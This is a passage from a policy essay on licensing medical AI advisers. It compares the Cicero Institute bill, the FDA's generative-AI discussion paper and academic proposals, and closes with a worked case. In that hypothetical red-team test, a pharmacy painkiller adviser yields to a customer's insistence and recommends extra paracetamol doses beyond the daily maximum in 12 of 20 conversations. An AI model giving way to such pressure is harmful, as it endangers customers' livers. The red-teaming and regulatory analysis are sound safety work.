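Utah's prescription-renewal system would probably start at L2 and move to L3 when physicians stopped reviewing every case. The pharmacy's painkiller adviser is harder to place because it could need a licence for some conversations and not for others. Advice on minor conditions, such as a sore knee, needs no licence. But a customer with black stools may have a time-sensitive condition, and advising her could require an L1 licence. The pharmacy chain wouldn't know whether a conversation required a licence until the customer described her symptoms.

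Applicants for any licence must show malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and a plan for closing down safely. Systems at L2 and L3 also need a physician as medical director. The state has 30 days to check that the application is complete and another 90 to decide, with a possible 30-day extension for ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, a company that swears it meets the minimum requirements automatically gets a provisional licence, which lasts up to 90 days or until the state decides.

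Successful applicants normally start with a two-year provisional licence. The state regulator can limit the area, the number of patients and the conditions treated, or require physicians to review a set number of cases. But the limits on area and patient numbers don't apply to certain patients with high needs, including people with a terminal illness, if a physician refers them and they consent.

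To get a full licence, a system must do at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider and meet the state's published safety benchmarks. The company must then report on the system's performance every year. It must also keep a record of each software version for two years. This excludes outside components the company can't access, such as a general-purpose language model, so an investigator might be able to recover the system's instructions but not the model that processed them.

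The bill does not mention red-teaming. The regulator could add it to the benchmarks, but six of the nine members of an advisory board would have to approve if the addition created a significant new barrier to entry. To refuse a licence, the regulator must give written findings backed by substantial evidence. A recorded attack that worked repeatedly might meet that standard, but somebody would have to find the attack before the deadline.

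The Cicero Institute argues that delays in licensing also harm patients, because many already wait too long for care. That is a good reason to set regulators a deadline, but not to issue a licence when they miss it. The company could instead be entitled to a refund of its fee and a hearing within two weeks.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
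| Licence covers | A base model | An AI system in a particular setting | A company's clinical service |
| Entry test | Minimum score for each function | Human median on medical exams | State benchmarks |
| Supervised period | Pilot in accredited centres | Set number of patients | Usually two years, with limits the state chooses |
| Red-teaming | Not among the listed steps | Not among the listed steps | Not mentioned |
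| Who would do it | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| What blocks a licence | Score below a minimum | Exam below the median, or inadequate supervised work | Missed benchmark or documented safety risk |

### The FDA's version of the exam

The FDA has begun to consider a similar approach within device law. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is open for comment until 19 October. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper cites Bergman and his co-authors and proposes ten areas of testing, followed by clinical checks that could range from a review of old patient records to a randomised trial.

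One of the ten areas includes adversarial prompting, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift outside the product's scope. Refusing too many legitimate questions also counts as a failure. The people who judge the results should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. The paper sets no maximum attack success rate.

Device makers would have to evaluate the finished product, whereas Bressman and his colleagues would license the base model. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion that a system might have to match either a median clinician or the consensus of a qualified panel. The consensus would usually be the harder standard because panel members can correct one another's mistakes.

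None of this is policy yet, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal rules could take months or years. The paper also asks whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before launch if devices are monitored more closely afterwards. Innolitics supports that approach, but it helps companies through FDA review and would benefit from an easier route to market.

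### How far the human comparison holds

A medical exam can't test everything a doctor does, so examiners assume that someone who has been through medical school and answers well also has related abilities, such as noticing when a patient looks frightened. This assumption is weaker for a language model. In *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?*, a Medscape article that the blog Awesome Capital reposted, the neurology resident and AI ethicist Liam McCoy describes a "fragile frontier", where a model does extremely well on one test and fails badly on another. He wants tests designed for AI rather than adapted from doctors' exams.

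An exam that everybody passes gives no information about these other abilities. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates know when to send a customer to hospital. If 76 of those 80 pass an exam but only six of the other 20 do, then 93% of the people who pass have the skill. If all 100 pass, the share is still 80%.

Licensing an AI system for a narrow scope makes it easier to test. If a painkiller adviser may discuss only non-prescription painkillers with adults, the regulator can test how well it does that work instead of inferring this from its general medical knowledge. But the software must also keep to its scope, even though customers will ask about their children and their prescriptions.

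Another difference is that every copy of an AI system has the same faults. If 1,000 pharmacists each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new drug warning, and each advises five affected customers, about ten pharmacists will misread it and about 50 customers will get bad advice. If one AI adviser with the same 1% chance of error serves all 5,000 customers, there is a 99% chance that none of them get bad advice and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is still 50 customers, but a regulator has to be ready for 5,000. A customer who asks another copy for a second opinion will probably get the same mistake.

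Thorough testing is also practical because copies of an AI adviser share the same faults. No board could test every pharmacist on 30,000 cases, but it could test one version of an adviser on that many and apply the result to every copy. A repair can also reach all the copies at once.

Those advantages disappear if the copies change after the test. A supplier that updates its system monthly and retests it annually will release 11 of every 12 versions without a full test. A licence could instead name the exact version of every component and lapse when one changes, unless the regulator approved the change in advance. This works only if the supplier knows when the underlying model has changed. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes with their model vendors.

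These replies answer much of the objection, but they make licensing look more like the device approval it was supposed to replace. A licence for one version of one product with a narrow use gives up most of the flexibility that Bressman and his colleagues wanted. Licensing would still add supervised practice before full approval and a board that monitors the system afterwards.

### Objections from the journal's editors

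In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) responded to a proposal that Bressman and his colleagues had made in the same journal. They call it a "clever thought experiment" and like the idea of matching supervision to the task. They also think models can make mistakes similar to people's, such as lapses of judgement.

Their main reservation is that someone must evaluate each model's potential for harm before patients use it, so some central regulation will probably remain necessary. Red-teaming would provide part of that evaluation. They also ask who would be liable for mistakes and doubt whether licensing boards could develop enough expertise in AI.

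Bressman and his colleagues divide liability according to how autonomously the AI system acts, but the division could be hard to apply. A clinician who supervises 200 conversations at once is formally in charge but has little chance to catch a dangerous reply and intervene. A licence could deal with this by limiting how many conversations one person supervises.

### Using the law that already exists

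*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, a 2019 article by the legal scholar Claudia Haupt, argues that regulators should begin with the law on human advisers, including licensing, malpractice, and the duties of loyalty and care that professionals owe their clients. Under this approach, a supervising professional's licence is enough for now if she understands the technology well enough to supervise it, but an AI system that advises people without supervision should need its own licence before it gives advice.

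Haupt wrote when AI rarely advised people on its own. Now that people take their questions directly to chatbots, her exception covers a large part of the problem. Her approach still helps with law and finance, where a firm can be held to an adviser's duty of loyalty without first creating a "residency". She also addresses the objection that licensing advice means licensing speech, arguing that the First Amendment neither prevents states from licensing professionals nor protects bad professional advice from malpractice claims.

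She would leave licensing with the states because they already regulate the professions. Critics worry that states lack technical expertise, but she replies that they overlook the expertise within the profession itself. Utah's experience partly supports her view, since members of its medical and pharmacy boards objected to drugs included in the AI pilot. But a doctor who knows that a drug is dangerous may not know how to make a chatbot recommend it, so a board would also need engineers.

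The opinion piece that CLEAR summarises rejects licences for algorithms. It would instead require the organisations that develop and deploy the algorithms to test accuracy, disclose limitations, provide human oversight, identify conflicts of interest, keep records and pay for foreseeable harm.

This would be easier to extend across medicine, law and finance than three separate exams, and it would make clear who has to act when a system changes. But these duties don't by themselves require a company to get permission before launch, and a client can sue only after noticing the harm. Liability for foreseeable harm gives a careful company a reason to red-team its system, but a careless one may prefer not to have a written record of the faults. A regulator could take away that choice by requiring the tests.

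The two approaches can be combined. The Cicero bill already licenses a company rather than an algorithm and holds it to a professional standard of care. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether an outsider should examine the system before the public can use it.

### A system that fails one red-team scenario

Suppose the pharmacy chain applies for a licence to let its painkiller adviser answer customers directly. On the same 1,500 routine questions, the adviser makes 18 mistakes and pharmacists make 30. The adviser also handles 299 emergencies correctly. These results meet the standard the regulator set beforehand.

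An independent red team then finds a serious fault. In its test conversations, a customer has taken the day's maximum dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), is still in pain, and insists that her doctor allows more. The adviser eventually recommends another dose in 12 of 20 conversations, even though too much paracetamol can destroy the liver.

The chain expects 100,000 conversations a month and estimates from its records that 50 will involve a customer like this. At the red team's success rate, about 30 of those customers would get dangerous advice each month. Because the red team made only 20 attempts, the true number could be anywhere from about 18 to 40. The fault affects so few conversations that the 1,500 routine questions had a 64% chance of missing it.

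| Decision | Dangerous replies a month from this fault | Customers who lose the service |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the licence | None | All 100,000 |
| Exclude questions about paracetamol | About 0.6, if the exclusion misses 2% of them | About 20,000 |
| Approve now, repair within 60 days | About 30 until the repair | None |
| Approve after repair and 299 clean retests | Probably no more than 0.5 | None, but all must wait |

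Refusal prevents this harm but may cause others. If customers with only a leaflet make the wrong decision 8% of the time, and the adviser is wrong 1.2% of the time, refusal could cause up to 6,800 more mistakes a month. Most would be minor, and some customers would ask a pharmacist instead, so the actual harm is probably much lower.

Approving the adviser immediately and allowing 60 days to fix it is the worst choice here. About 60 people could get dangerous advice in that time, many of them honest customers in pain who misunderstood their doctor. A warning on the website wouldn't protect someone who already believes she has permission.

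The regulator should start with the narrower licence and require the system to send every paracetamol question to a pharmacist. Ordinary software can catch the drug's name and common brands before the model replies, though testers should also try misspellings and descriptions such as "the white tablets for fever". Meanwhile, the chain can fix the fault and test the system on 299 new versions of the conversation. Marking these would take pharmacists about 25 hours at five minutes each. The chain must also repeat the performance test.

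If all 299 conversations are safe, the regulator can add paracetamol to the licence. It should limit the permission to the tested version and have pharmacists review real conversations in which customers ask to exceed the maximum dose. These customers may push harder than the testers did, so the estimate of 0.5 dangerous replies a month could be too low.

If only an expert could trigger a fault, and only at his own risk, the regulator could reasonably approve the adviser with a deadline for fixing it. A false dose sheet would justify refusal because it could harm every customer.

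Before settling on the paracetamol exclusion, the red team should press the adviser just as insistently about ibuprofen and aspirin. If it gives in on those too, it yields to pressure about doses in general, and excluding one drug won't fix the problem. The regulator should then refuse to let the adviser deal with customers directly, but could still let it draft replies for a pharmacist to check.
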